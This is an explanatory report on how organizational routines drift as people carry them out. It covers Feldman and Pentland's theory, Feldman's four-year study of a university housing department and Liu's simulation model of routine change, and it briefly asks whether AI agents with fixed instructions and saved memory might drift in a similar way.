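# How organizational routines drift as they are carried out, and whether AI agents with fixed instructions drift the same way

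## What a routine is and what it means for one to drift

An organizational routine is a repeated way for several people to do a piece of work together. Examples include hiring staff, setting prices, shipping orders, and handing intensive care patients over to the next shift of doctors. Economists and organization theorists have written about routines since the 1940s because they make up so much of an organization's work. For most of that time, they treated routines as the part of an organization that stays the same. In the 1990s, researchers who watched the work closely began to argue that routines also change from within, because people keep carrying them out. This argument grew into a field called routine dynamics.

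### Routines as programs

*What Is Routine Dynamics?*, a history and glossary of the field by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, traces the older view of routines to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1947 that people with limited powers of reasoning fall back on simple rules to save time and thought. In 1958 James March and Simon called routines "performance programs", meaning fixed responses to a defined stimulus that people have learned over time. Hiring fits this description fairly well. When someone resigns, an advertisement, a shortlist, interviews and an offer follow, and nobody has to search for a way to fill the post or decide much about how to do it. Richard Cyert and March added in 1963 that stable operating procedures let a firm cope with uncertainty and still reach decisions.

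Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter brought the idea into evolutionary economics in 1982. They described routines as the regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms. Like genes, routines determined which firms survived in their environment. They also served as the firm's memory, since an organization keeps its know-how by using it. Finally, they worked as truces. The personnel office and the department managers may disagree about who should pick new staff, for example, but an established way of hiring spares them the fight each time. All three functions require stability, because selection cannot favor a trait that changes every time it is copied, and a truce fails if people reopen it at every vacancy.

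All of these writers accepted that routines can change. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list them among the scholars who likened routines to computer programs, and observe that some of those scholars also wrote of routines adapting or mutating. Cyert and March, quoted in Feldman's *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000), defended their approach by saying that many rules change slowly, so a model of a firm needs only modest changes in them. A later line of work, on the capabilities of firms, assumed that people carry out routines as designed, and attributed change to separate higher-level routines that alter the ordinary ones. The disagreement that followed was therefore mostly about how much routines change and where the change comes from. On the older view, the ordinary running of a routine contributes very little to change.

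In fieldwork reported in 1994, Brian Pentland and Henry Rueter found that people performed routines with more variety than earlier research had allowed for. They noted that even selling stamps or serving fast food takes effort and comes out differently from one customer to the next. They compared a routine to a grammar, which permits many sentences. In their account, a routine is a set of possible patterns from which people produce particular performances, but the repertoire of actions and the rules for combining them stay fixed. Feldman went into a university housing department to learn what keeps routines stable and found most of them changing. She concluded that the repertoire and the rules can change as well.

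In experiments also from 1994, however, Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan found reason to expect routines to persist. They traced this stability partly to the way people store routines, as procedural memory that is spread across several people and hard to discuss. This may also explain why people fail to notice when a routine changes, since they would have trouble describing how it went before.

### The idea, the occasion and the paperwork

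Most researchers now use the definition from Feldman and Pentland (2003), *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, in which a routine is "a repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions, involving multiple actors". A company that has moved its headquarters only once has no moving routine, because the pattern must be repeated. A recruiter's habit of reading applications over breakfast is not a routine either, because it involves only one person. "Interdependent" means that one person's action depends on another's; for example, the manager cannot interview until the personnel office has sent the shortlist. People must also be able to recognize the pattern, so that colleagues who hear that the sales department is hiring know roughly what is going on and what comes next.

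People also carry out a routine to accomplish a task, which distinguishes it from many other things they do repeatedly. Feldman and colleagues classify hiring as both a practice and a routine, but shaking hands and giving gifts only as practices.

Feldman and Pentland's main step was to distinguish two aspects of every routine. The *ostensive aspect* is the routine in general, the pattern that participants recognize and refer to. For hiring, it is the idea that one advertises, screens, interviews, checks references and makes an offer. The *performative aspect* consists, in their words, of "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". Suppose a company needed an accounts clerk last March. The manager interviewed four people on a Tuesday, telephoned two former employers on Wednesday and made an offer on Friday. That sequence was one performance, or *run*, of the hiring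 routine.

The company also has a six-page hiring policy on the personnel office's website. The policy is an *artifact*, which is a written rule, form, checklist or program that describes or supports a routine but is not the routine itself. If the website went down for a year, the managers would probably go on hiring much as before. The policy could also stay online for twenty years after the company stopped hiring and no longer had a hiring routine. Because researchers had long confused the two, Pentland and Feldman in 2005 placed artifacts outside the system that generates a routine. Luciana D'Adderio moved them back in six years later, arguing that people rarely act without forms, software and rules in front of them.

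It is just as easy to confuse the policy with the ostensive aspect, because both are general. Feldman and Pentland warn against this. The policy is a single text, whereas the general idea of hiring lies unevenly across the people who take part, and each of them understands it from where he or she stands. For the department manager hiring begins when someone resigns. For the personnel officer it begins when the finance director approves the post, and for the payroll clerk with a signed contract. These ideas overlap enough for the work to get done, and they need not agree on every point. (Later researchers moved the ostensive aspect away from what participants have in mind and toward the pattern that their actions form.)

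According to Feldman and Pentland, people use the general idea of a routine to guide what they do, to account for it afterwards and to refer to it. For example, a manager new to the company asks a colleague how hiring works there, and later, when a rejected candidate complains, she defends herself by explaining that she took the usual steps. Without the general idea, nobody could name the pattern or repeat it. Feldman and Pentland also argue that performances create the general idea, maintain it and modify it. Modification has no counterpart in the picture of routines as programs, because running a computer program does not ordinarily rewrite it, however many times it is run.

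### Where the two words come from

The history of the terms "ostensive" and "performative" explains some of the confusion around them. An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing at something that already exists, as when a parent points at a cat and says "cat". In *The power of associations* (1986), the French sociologist Bruno Latour used "ostensive" for a view he rejected, that society is an object already in place and the sociologist's task is to identify it correctly. He proposed a performative definition instead, in which society exists through everyone's efforts to define it and hold it together, much as a dance exists only while people are dancing.

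Latour's main example was power. He argued that a director's authority gets nothing done by itself. When one of her orders takes effect, it is because a chain of other people acted on it, each for their own reasons and each adapting it a little. Power is therefore the result of these people's actions and cannot explain them. For Latour, sociologists had to choose between the two definitions.

Feldman stayed fairly close to this when she brought the terms into the study of routines in 2000. She distinguished ostensive routines, which exist in principle and may be empty of active thought, from routines as people enact them, which include thinking and feeling. In 2003, she and Pentland took the terms, which had named alternative accounts of society, and used them for two aspects of the same routine. They read Latour as holding that power exists both in principle and in practice, and proposed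 that a routine likewise has both aspects and needs both.

Latour, from whom the term "ostensive" is borrowed, had complained that people who rely on ostensive definitions mistake "what is glued for the glue" by treating the pattern as the cause of the actions that make it up. Feldman and Pentland wrote in 2003 that participants' subjective understanding is the glue that binds actions into a recognizable routine, which sounds rather like that mistake. Feldman and colleagues reply in their handbook chapter that the newer usage guards against it by always tying the pattern to the performances. They borrow a comparison with color. Physics defines blue by wavelength, but people know blue from the blue things they have seen and could point to. In the same way, people at the company know what hiring is from the hires they have taken part in. If that is right, taking part in hires of a different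 sort should gradually change what "hiring" means to them, without any further cause.

### Drift and its neighbors

*Endogenous change* in a routine comes from carrying it out, rather than from an outside shock or an ordered redesign. *Drift* here means gradual, cumulative change in what people do that nobody decided on as a whole, although the individual steps may well be deliberate.

In the hiring example, the policy might be that managers check references after the interview. One spring, a strong candidate has another offer, so a manager calls the candidate's former employer first and saves a week. It goes well, and she does it again in the autumn. A colleague copies her, and two managers who join the following year learn it as the way the company hires. After three years, nearly all the managers call first and interview only candidates with warm references. The written policy hasn't changed,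 and nobody raised the change in a meeting. Each manager made a sensible decision about timing, but the company now rejects people without an interview if they parted badly with a former boss, which none of the managers decided it should do.

Feldman also cites a larger-scale case, Robert Burgelman's study of the chipmaker Intel. The company's product mix shifted because middle managers followed internal rules, although top management had not decided on the change.

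Change looks different when it comes from an outside shock, as when a new law forbids employers to contact referees without written consent and every manager in the company changes practice within a month. Connie Gersick and Richard Hackman listed five occasions on which groups change their habits: a novel situation, a failure, a milestone, an intervention that draws attention to the group's norms, and a change in the group's structure. Most of these interrupt the routine from outside. Failure is harder to place, since a bad hire is an outcome of the hiring routine itself. If the managers respond by adding a second interview, the change is endogenous by the definition above, even if it felt sudden, because it came from running the routine.

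An ordered redesign has an author and a date, as when a personnel director issues a new policy on the first of January and tells the managers to follow it. In practice, redesign and drift can each lead to the other. The director may write the new policy because she has noticed that everyone already telephones referees first, in which case her order makes an existing drift official. The managers may also follow her policy to the letter in January and loosely by June.

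Drift is hardest to distinguish from ordinary variation. No two hires go the same way. An interviewer falls ill, a candidate lives abroad, or someone forgets to call a referee. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016) caution in *Beyond Routines as Things* that variation is easily mistaken for change, and they take from Cohen the point that a routine can vary a great deal without changing. Sometimes variation keeps the result constant, as when the manager moves an interview to a video call so that the candidate abroad gets the same hearing as the rest. In *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines*, Howard-Grenville (2005) used her observations of a high-tech manufacturer to ask why a routine that people perform flexibly may still persist for years.

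Variation becomes drift when some of it persists. Suppose that managers forget the reference check in one hire out of ten, at random, and that no omission affects the next. After a decade the rate is still about one in ten, so the routine has varied without drifting. Now suppose that each omission makes the next a little more likely, because the manager saw that it did no harm or because a newcomer watched and thought it was normal. Then the rate can climb, and the check may disappear. *Variation* is the chance that an action in a run differs from what past practice would have produced, and *retention* is how many past runs shape the next one. Feldman and colleagues note in the 2016 essay that people keep a departure for many reasons, such as that it is easier, more effective, more fun, or a better fit with another routine. People may also keep a departure without knowing that they made one.

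This makes drift hard to observe. Routines tend to look stable to someone who watches briefly and from a distance. If two hires are carried out differently, an observer needs to see a long series of them to tell whether the second began a lasting change or was a one-time exception. It also helps to know what the participants could have carried over from one run to the next, since variations can't accumulate unless something carries them forward.

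### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action such as a search or an edit to a file, reading the result and choosing again. Its developer or user writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each run begins, and can keep the wording identical every time. A system prompt resembles the old idea of a routine as a program, but it is perhaps closer to the hiring policy, because it describes how to do work and the model still has to apply it. At each step the model reads its *context*, all the text available to it at that point, including its instructions and the record of its earlier actions. An early shortcut therefore stays in the context and may influence what the model does two hundred steps later. The context is usually discarded when the run ends, and the next run starts from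 the system prompt alone. Differences between such runs would be variation that does not affect later runs. Many agents, however, also have *agent memory*, meaning notes, examples or skills that the agent saves in one run and reads in a later one. This memory could carry a departure forward much as the managers' recollections do. Experiments are needed to tell whether agents do drift within a long run, or from one run to the next, while their instructions stay fixed.

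## How carrying out a routine changes it

In Feldman and Pentland's theory, people use the pattern of a routine to guide, account for and refer to their performances of it, and those performances create, maintain and modify the pattern. Because the pattern and the performances affect each other, a routine could change as people carry it out, without a shock or an order to change.

### The six links

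The pattern guides a manager from one step of a hire to the next, but she still has to choose a newspaper to advertise in, how many people to interview, and what to do about a candidate who can only come on a Sunday. Feldman and colleagues argue in their handbook chapter that the actions in a routine are too varied for rules to determine, so people rely on practical sense. Runs of the routine therefore vary even when everyone means to follow the pattern.

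People mostly account for a routine after carrying it out, and their accounts can make runs look more alike than they were. The handbook chapter cites Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office procedure for filing in triplicate, which had seven clearly defined steps. Following the steps in a real office quickly became complicated, and the staff needed practical sense to make it look in the end as if they had kept to the sequence. Someone who saw only the finished files would presumably have learned little about how the work varied.

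People also refer to a routine by name. In the housing department that Feldman studied, if a colleague said "now we are doing hiring", staff would have known which rules and actions she meant. A name saves a lot of explanation, but it can also hide a change. For example, managers who have started to telephone referees before the interview still call the routine "hiring".

Hires also shape the pattern, and a company's first few create it. Later hires done in the usual way maintain it by reminding people how hiring is done and showing newcomers. A hire done differently can modify it by giving people another example to draw on next time. One hire often does several of these things. The manager who calls a referee early, for example, keeps the usual advertisement, shortlist and offer, and changes only the order of two steps.

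Routines can change even though a loop like this might be expected to lock them in place, since people act on the pattern and their actions then strengthen it. Bucher and Langley raised this problem in a study of a new surgical routine, which Feldman and colleagues discuss in their 2016 essay. Bucher and Langley argued that people who are used to the old pattern need spaces in which to reflect on it and experiment with another. Dittrich and colleagues, who studied how a start-up shipped live cell samples, emphasized talk, because the participants could try out a change in conversation before anyone made it. Both explanations require people to stop and think together. Feldman's earlier explanation, from the housing department, requires only that people react to the results of each run.

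### From one departure to the usual way

Most departures from a pattern don't change it. A departure becomes part of the pattern only if somebody notices it, people repeat it, and they come to recognize it as how the thing is done.

The first condition requires only that somebody notice the action, even if nobody recognizes it as a departure. A newcomer who watches a manager phone a referee before the interview can't tell that the call has come early, because he has never seen anyone hired any other way.

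If only one manager repeats a departure from the routine, it remains her personal habit. For the routine to change, others have to copy the departure or at least adjust to it, which requires some contact with her. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002), in *Organizational Routines as Sources of Connections and Understandings*, describe how routines themselves create such contact. For example, a manager who wants to advertise a post has to speak to the public relations department, where she learns what national and local newspapers charge and perhaps what other managers did in a similar position. Through many such exchanges, people build a shared understanding of what to do in a particular run of the routine and why. The same contacts can also stop a departure from spreading. If the public relations officer mentions that nobody in the organization advertises locally, the manager will probably drop the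 idea. Feldman and Rafaeli therefore expect these contacts to support both stability and adaptation.

Recognition comes last, and one sign of it is a shift in who has to explain their choice. At first, a manager who calls referees before interviewing needs a reason, such as a candidate with another offer. Once the practice has entered the pattern, colleagues ask managers who still interview first why they do so. By then people use the new order to guide, account for and refer to hiring, and it is protected by the same loop that used to protect the old order.

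### Four years in a housing department

Feldman observed similar changes in the student housing department of a large state university, which housed about 10,000 single students and 4,000 family members. She began with twenty unstructured interviews, asking people what their jobs were and how they did them. Members of the department then identified five routines: budgeting for the buildings, hiring, training the student staff, moving students in at the start of the year, and closing the halls at the end. Each took place once a year and involved many people. She chose them because she thought they were the least likely to change.

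Over the next four years she spent about 1,750 hours observing, taking part and talking with people. She went to every relevant meeting she knew of and could fit in, and she shadowed four supervisors and three of their subordinates at busy times. In the last year she also took part in budget discussions, taught a class connected with the hiring routine, served on a committee that wrote a report on one of the jobs, and collected 10,000 e-mails.

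Most of Feldman's observations come from Residential Life, the unit responsible for order and community in the halls. It had a few central administrators working outside the halls and roughly one building director per hall. The resident staff, students who lived in the halls and helped run them, worked under the directors. Feldman's article describes changes in four of the five routines and omits budgeting, which she considered too complex to explain in the space.

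Damage assessment was part of closing the halls. Resident staff inspected the rooms, and the department charged the occupants for whatever they had broken. Students were hard to meet with in the last weeks because of exams, parents and farewells, so staff often inspected the rooms after the students had left. The department had no trouble collecting the money, but the building directors complained that parents paid too easily. A director often dealt only with the father's secretary, and the student who had done the damage might never hear about it. The directors saw it as their job to help young people learn to live away from home, which included looking after a room.

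One director then devised an inventory of each room's furniture and condition. Residents and staff filled it in together at the beginning of the year. Before the residents moved out, they went over it again, ideally with both roommates present, and worked out who was responsible for any damage. Other directors began to use the system in the second year of the study, and all of them used it by the end of the fourth. It was a worse way to recover costs than the old routine, because it took more people and required appointments at the busiest time of the year. The old routine brought in the money, but it also turned the directors into bill collectors. They disliked that result, so they changed the routine the next time they carried it out.

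*Move-in* brought 10,000 students to a dozen halls over a three-day weekend. Each hall used to handle arrivals in its own way, which led to traffic jams, long waits and lasting anger among parents. A central administrator took over and arranged with the city police to make the streets outside the halls one-way and divert through traffic. Families had thirty minutes to unload, with help from student welcoming committees, and then parked in satellite lots.

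Once traffic was moving, smaller obstructions became worth attention. Over the years, vendors had begun selling carpet remnants in the lobbies and just outside the doors, where they blocked the way in. After much negotiation about who could sell and under what restrictions, the department gave them their own site. Clearing the lobbies would have done little for families still stuck in their cars for an hour, and Feldman remarks that the effort would have made no sense without the earlier changes.

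Then the athletic department, without telling Housing, scheduled the first home football game for the Saturday when students normally began to arrive. The stadium was one of the country's largest, and the streets around it could not be closed on a game day. Housing moved the dates so that nearly all the students arrived before the weekend, and organized activities to keep them busy until classes began. After the observation period ended, Feldman heard that the athletic director was now serving ice cream to the new arrivals. The game was an outside shock, but the administrators were defending a standard of smooth move-ins that came from earlier runs of their own routine. They had no such standard to defend when every move-in caused a traffic jam.

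*Hiring and training* changed together. Residential Life hired about 350 resident staff a year, and applicants had to apply separately to every hall that interested them. Almost everyone involved thought this was inefficient. A central administrator organized a single process, using many ideas the building directors had developed over the years. Applicants went to an information meeting, visited three halls and ranked them, and attended two classes where current staff evaluated them in group exercises. Those who scored above a certain level went on to interviews in the halls. The directors then met to compare lists and settle conflicts, so each successful applicant received one offer.

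People generally agreed that the new hiring process produced staff of more uniform quality. The central administrators took advantage of this by creating groups of specialists in subjects such as eating disorders and drug and alcohol abuse. Each group had a member from every hall and an outside expert to advise it. The change in hiring made this change in training much easier, because the groups relied on all the staff being able to absorb expert information and pass it on.

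The specialists also changed who heard about problems. Before they existed, a building director who learned of a suspected case of bulimia held meetings for her whole staff so they could support one another and the other residents. In a later case, a staff member went to the eating disorder specialist, who went to the outside expert. The building director found out only at the end of the year, when the resident would not move out, and felt he was "acting like an aggrieved landlord". The directors had supported central screening to save time, but it saved them none, and two steps later some of them knew less about what was happening in their own halls.

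### Repairing, expanding and striving

Feldman describes these histories as a cycle of plans, actions, outcomes and ideals. People plan a run, carry it out, and compare the result with the plan and with what they think the work is for. The comparison shapes the next plan. A result can also change people's ideals by showing them something they had not thought possible. Feldman distinguishes four kinds of outcome and three responses to them.

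| Outcome of a run | Response | Example from the housing department |
|---|---|---|
| It does not achieve what people intended | Repairing | The football schedule disrupts move-in, and Housing changes the dates |
| It has an unintended and unwelcome effect | Repairing | Damage assessment makes directors into bill collectors, and they adopt the inventory |
| It opens up a new possibility | Expanding | Uniformly qualified staff make a specialist system practical |
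| It falls short of an ideal | Striving | Administrators refine move-in further each year |

Repairing a routine can end in equilibrium because the goal stays the same. People alter the routine by trial and error until the fault disappears. They then have no reason to change it further, and a stable pattern can persist until something else goes wrong.

With expanding and striving, people's goals change as they carry out the routine. The move-in administrators kept changing the routine after traffic was flowing because by then they expected more of a move-in than they had before. Feldman compares striving to wanting to be a better teacher, a goal a person can always pursue further. She concludes that both responses have a high potential for continuous change.

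How long a routine keeps changing depends on how fast people's expectations rise. If each improvement raises expectations as much as it raises results, people stay as dissatisfied as before and keep changing the routine. If expectations rise more slowly than results, the gap shrinks and the routine will probably settle, though at a different point from where it started. Damage assessment may be an example of the second. Feldman counts it as striving as well as repairing, because the old routine also fell short of the directors' ideal of education. The meetings over the inventory gave staff a chance to do more educating, but to her knowledge nobody had used them for anything beyond their original purpose. Move-in is the only case in which she reports new improvements every year.

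Repairing does not always restore a routine. As Feldman and colleagues point out in the handbook chapter, the actions people take to keep a pattern going can add up to a new pattern. Suppose a manager adds a second interview after one bad hire and a written test after another, and her successor adds a trial day. Both only want hiring to work as well as it used to, yet after ten years of such repairs it could take twice as long and put off anyone who already has a job. This looks more like drift than anything in the move-in story does, because nobody was aiming at a new standard.

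Feldman used the social theorist William Sewell's work to explain why a routine might keep changing even after people get the results they first wanted. Sewell argued that people can carry a way of acting from one setting into another, and that the same resource can mean different things to different people. Housing first learned to work with outsiders when it needed the police to close streets. It later worked with the athletic department and brought outside experts into the training routine. Sewell's point about resources applies most clearly to the uniformly qualified staff, whom central administrators and building directors saw in opposite ways.

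### Participants who pull in different directions

The building directors wanted teams whose members had different strengths and resembled the students they lived among. Early in the fieldwork, Feldman sat in on a discussion of an applicant known for his partying. The staff expected him to keep partying if they hired him, which would be a problem, but they also expected him to get along with residents whom some of the other staff could not reach, so they hired him. A process that screened every applicant for maturity and self-confidence would be less likely to let such a person through.

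Before the redesign, this difference between directors and administrators had not mattered much, because both wanted hiring to take less time. It came into the open when they saw the results. The administrators then trained specialists, which made uniform staff more valuable to them, while the directors started bypassing the official hiring process to get less uniform staff. Both groups were responding sensibly to the same outcome, but they moved the routine in opposite directions. Feldman notes that Van de Ven and Poole's established model of purposeful change in organizations assumes consensus about the goal, but in the housing department conflict was also a source of change.

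Judgment can also keep a routine the same. Feldman (2003), in *A performative perspective on stability and change in organizational routines*, examined a routine that stayed stable even though its participants had been asked to change it. Feldman argues that people in this position may be thinking hard about which actions make sense in their organization, whereas the usual explanation for stability is that they repeat past actions without thinking. Participants decide whether to make the change based on their understanding of how the organization operates, including what they see their supervisors do. If they decide against it, their conduct also confirms for everyone else that the organization works this way. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect thoughtful participants to produce more change than inattentive ones.

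Geiger and Schröder (2014), in *Ever-Changing Routines?*, object that this approach gives individuals too much weight and rules too little. If every performance can remake the pattern, they ask, why do organizations so often stay the same while their members behave differently from one another? They answer that a rule states what people ought to do and remains in force after someone breaks it. According to them, after a violation the organization may deliberately leave the routine as it is, it may reflect on the rule and revise it, or the routine may drift.

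The administrators might have responded to the building directors' evasions by enforcing central screening, rewriting it to allow for varied teams, or ignoring the evasions as more and more directors bypassed it. Feldman does not report which happened. She does record that directors sometimes followed the administrators' rules happily, sometimes reluctantly, and sometimes not at all. This shows that the rules did not determine what people did, but not that the department's idea of how to hire had changed. A director who hides what she is doing from the central office may well know that the old rule still holds.

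### How much of this was drift

Administrators deliberately made much of the change in the housing study, which is often read as evidence that routines change by themselves. A central administrator planned the new move-in with the police, a central administrator, possibly the same one, organized the redesign of hiring, and the central administrators set up the specialist system. Problems that arose in running the routines, such as the previous year's traffic jams and duplicated applications, prompted people to redesign them, in the case of hiring from above. These changes support Feldman's claim that running a routine gives people cause to alter it, but they are weaker evidence that a routine changes when nobody decides to alter it.

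Redesign and gradual change can overlap. Feldman compares new rules to new words, which enter the dictionary only after people have used them for some time. The central screening process partly fit this pattern, since it drew on what the directors had already worked out in their halls. Some of what looked like an order from the center may have formalized changes that had built up over the years, although the article does not trace those changes individually.

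Damage assessment comes closer to drift. No administrator imposed the inventory, and it spread over about three years as one director after another adopted it. But one person designed it for a purpose the others shared, and it did what they wanted. The best example of drift is probably the series of changes from central screening to uniform staff, then to specialists, and finally to directors who did not hear about a resident in trouble. People chose each change, but nobody seems to have planned the overall result. The specialist system was itself a deliberate program, so the drift lies in the combined effect on the directors' work more than in any single routine.

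Feldman's method may also have picked up planned change more readily than drift. She chose to follow Residential Life partly because it did much of its coordinating in scheduled meetings, which she could attend. People bring complaints and proposals to meetings, but a shift that no one had noticed would rarely come up there or in e-mails. She would have had to catch it while shadowing someone. The study could have missed a good deal of drift, so the shortage of clear cases is not strong evidence that drift was rare.

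Feldman's findings from this one department are weak evidence about routines in which a supervisor checks every step or a change would disrupt the work of people far away. She passed over more mechanical routines because she was interested in work that leaves people some discretion. She still expected hiring, move-in and the other routines she studied to be hard cases for finding change, which would make the amount she found more impressive. But in her conclusion she lists several conditions that probably made change easier: the participants were mostly professionals who used their own judgment, their superiors supported attempts at change, and the parts of the organization were only loosely connected. She adds that such conditions are common in schools, hospitals, government agencies and many companies.

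Feldman also did not measure how fast the routines changed. An annual routine runs only about four times in four years. Four runs are enough to see that move-in changed from one year to the next and to learn why, but too few to estimate a rate or to tell a lasting trend from a burst of reform. Feldman could not say whether repeating a routine more often would make it change faster. People would have more occasions to alter it, but they might start the next run before they had time to think about the last one.

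## A mathematical model of drift through memory of past runs

Feldman observed too few runs to estimate a rate of change, and the staff had reasons for nearly everything they altered, so it is hard to tell how much a routine would change without such reasons. A simulation avoids both problems, because a computer can run a routine hundreds of times in a moment, and the modeler can leave out the reasons and see whether the routine still changes.

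*Dynamics of Organizational Routines* (Pentland, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which each run follows the record of earlier runs, with occasional random departures, and then joins that record. Peng Liu, one of the four authors, extended the model in a doctoral dissertation, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Digitized Organizational Routines* (2013). The dissertation sets out each step and adds selection among runs and the use of software, both of which could keep a routine from changing.

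### The history matrix

The model represents a routine as an *action network*, a map whose nodes are actions and whose links show which action follows which, and how often. Liu's example is part of a university's process for hiring professors. The department identifies candidates, screens them and submits a list to the provost, a senior university officer. The provost's office approves nine lists in ten, and the department then interviews the people on an approved list. If the office rejects the list, the department identifies more candidates.

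The *history matrix*, H, represents this map numerically. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that action j comes next after someone does action i.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify candidates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Screen candidates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Submit the list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4. Office approves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
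| 5. Office rejects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Interview | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To produce a run, the program starts in row 1, picks the next action at random according to the probabilities in that row, and moves to the row for the action it picked. It stops when it reaches a row of zeros. With this matrix it usually produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6. Occasionally the first list fails and the second passes, which produces 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6. Only the current action affects the choice of the next (a first-order Markov model), so the second list has the same one-in-ten chance of rejection as the first.

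Each run then feeds back into the matrix:

1. The program draws a run from H.
2. It varies the run. Each action has a probability V of changing, which means that the program deletes it, replaces it or inserts another action beside it. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 might become 1, 2, 4, or 1, 2, 8, 4, or 1, 2, 3, 8, 4.
3. In some versions of the model, it discards the run if it fails a test. This is selection.
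4. It adds the run to a moving window of the last R runs, drops the oldest one, and recalculates H from the runs now in the window.

V is the model's measure of variation, and R is its measure of retention. For the recalculation, Liu divides the number of times that action j followed action i by the number of runs in the window. The result is a probability as long as no run repeats an action. When runs contain loops, the entries in a row can add up to more than one, and the program has to rescale them.

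The program draws all replacements and insertions from a fixed set of actions. Liu mostly used ten actions and got similar results with five and with twenty.

The matrix represents the ostensive aspect of the routine, although researchers disagree about whether a pattern is nothing more than its history. If R is 0, past runs have no effect on later ones and the process is stationary, meaning that runs still differ but their underlying probabilities stay the same. An AI agent that starts every run from the same system prompt and saves nothing roughly fits this case from one run to the next, though the model includes nothing equivalent to a fixed text that the agent rereads at each step.

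### One deviation among ten runs

The simplest interesting case is a single choice between two options. The calculation below is this report's own, not Liu's.

Suppose R is 10, and after each interview a manager either calls the candidate's former employers or goes straight to an offer. Managers made the call in the first nine of the last ten hires and skipped it in the latest. With no further variation and no selection, each manager chooses an option with probability equal to its share of the last ten hires, so the next manager skips the call with probability 1/10.

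The odd hire stays in the window for ten more hires. As long as nobody has copied it, each of those hires has a 9 in 10 chance of including the call. The chance that nobody ever copies it is therefore 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

We can find the chance that skipping the call becomes the only practice by giving each hire in the window a weight equal to the number of future hires it will still influence. The newest hire has a weight of 10, the one before it 9, and so on down to 1 for the oldest. W is the total weight of the hires in which someone skipped the call. It starts at 10, because the only such hire is the newest.

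W changes from hire to hire, but on average it stays the same. If k of the ten hires in the window lack the call, each loses one unit of weight at the next hire, which lowers W by k. The new hire arrives with a weight of 10 and lacks the call with probability k/10, so it adds k to W on average, which offsets the loss.

There is always some chance of ten identical hires in a row, so the window eventually fills up with one option, and after that nothing can change. If the call survives, W ends at 0. If it disappears, W ends at 10 + 9 + … + 1, which is 55. For the average to remain at 10, the call must disappear with probability 10/55, or about 18%. For a window of any length R, the same argument gives a probability of R divided by R(R + 1)/2, or 2/(R + 1).

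| Runs in the window (R) | Nobody ever copies the deviation | People copy it, but it dies out | It becomes the only practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| 50 | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Lengthening the memory from ten runs to fifty hardly affects whether anyone copies a deviation, but it greatly affects what happens afterwards, because the copies have to outlast many more hires of the old kind. If nobody has copied the deviation by the time it is the oldest of ten remembered runs, its weight has fallen from 10 to 1 and its chance of taking over has fallen to 1/55, or about 2%.

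The 18% chance applies to each deviation, so the overall chance of a takeover grows with repetition. If managers skip the call on four separate occasions, far enough apart for each deviation to die out or take over before the next, the chance that at least one takes over is about 55%. With a memory of fifty hires, that chance is about 15%.

In this example, skipping the call saves no time, the managers have no other reason to prefer it, and nobody has to notice that the call is gone. Population geneticists use "drift" for much the same process, in which a gene variant becomes common or vanishes depending on who happens to reproduce. Once the call has disappeared, a single manager who makes it has the same 18% chance of bringing it back for good, so the process favors neither direction. Feldman's staff changed their routines because they disliked the results, but a routine can evidently lose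 a step without such dissatisfaction, as long as people copy a limited number of recent runs and sometimes depart from them.

### A thousand random networks

Real routines have more than one choice, and several deviations may be present at once. Liu interviewed 70 part-time business students by telephone about processes at their workplaces. The average process had about 12 actions, with 5 branch points and 2 loops. If V is 0.05, nearly half the runs of a 12-action routine will contain at least one variation, which is too many to follow by hand.

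Liu therefore ran the model on 1,000 networks with random links. R ranged from 1 to 50. Liu gives the maximum for V as 0.05 in one passage and 0.1 in another. The main results probably used 0.05, because V spans only about 0.05 in the summary statistics. After 50 runs and again after 500, Liu compared each network with its starting point.

The comparison measured the magnitude and direction of change. The *magnitude* is the number of matrix entries that changed from zero to nonzero or from nonzero to zero. The *direction* is +1 if the network gained links overall, −1 if it lost them, and 0 if the number stayed the same. Liu multiplied the two to get a score, the evolutionary trajectory, and used regression to estimate how it depended on the network's complexity (its number of links), on V and on R. The coefficients below are standardized, so a coefficient of 0.135 for V means that an increase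 of one standard deviation in V is associated with an increase of 0.135 standard deviations in the score.

| | After 50 runs | After 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.405 | −0.425 |
| Variation (V) | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| Retention (R) | −0.134 | −0.054 (statistically weak) |

Complexity has by far the largest effect, which Liu attributes partly to the fact that a network with nearly every possible link can only lose links, while a single path can only gain them. Starting from random networks probably exaggerates this effect. Liu's figures imply that the random networks averaged at least 43 links, whereas the networks that Liu modeled on the interviews had 18. On average, about 50 entries in the matrix had switched after 50 runs and about 51 after 500, which suggests that much of the change came from networks with far more links than a real routine losing many of them early on.

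Variation adds links, but how many it adds depends on retention. In the 50-run results, the coefficient for variation is 0.021 when memory is short and 0.235 when it is long. A short window soon drops an unusual run and the links it introduced, while a long window keeps them as more unusual runs arrive, so the new links accumulate.

Liu's complexity-neutral frontier is the set of combinations of V and R at which a network is expected neither to gain nor to lose links. A routine with more variation than this becomes more complex, and one with less moves toward *lock-in*, a single fixed sequence of actions. People who remember more runs have to vary more to stay on the frontier if the routine has low or moderate complexity, but slightly less if it is complex. Michigan State University's *Help for Simulation* describes an interactive version in which the user can adjust V and R while the routine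 runs. The matrix turns red as complexity increases and blue as it decreases.

Liu found the balance line surprising because other researchers had argued that routines inevitably lock in. For the study of drift, it matters more that a routine on the line can keep changing. Particular links come and go while the number of links stays steady, so an observer who measured only how orderly the routine was would miss the change.

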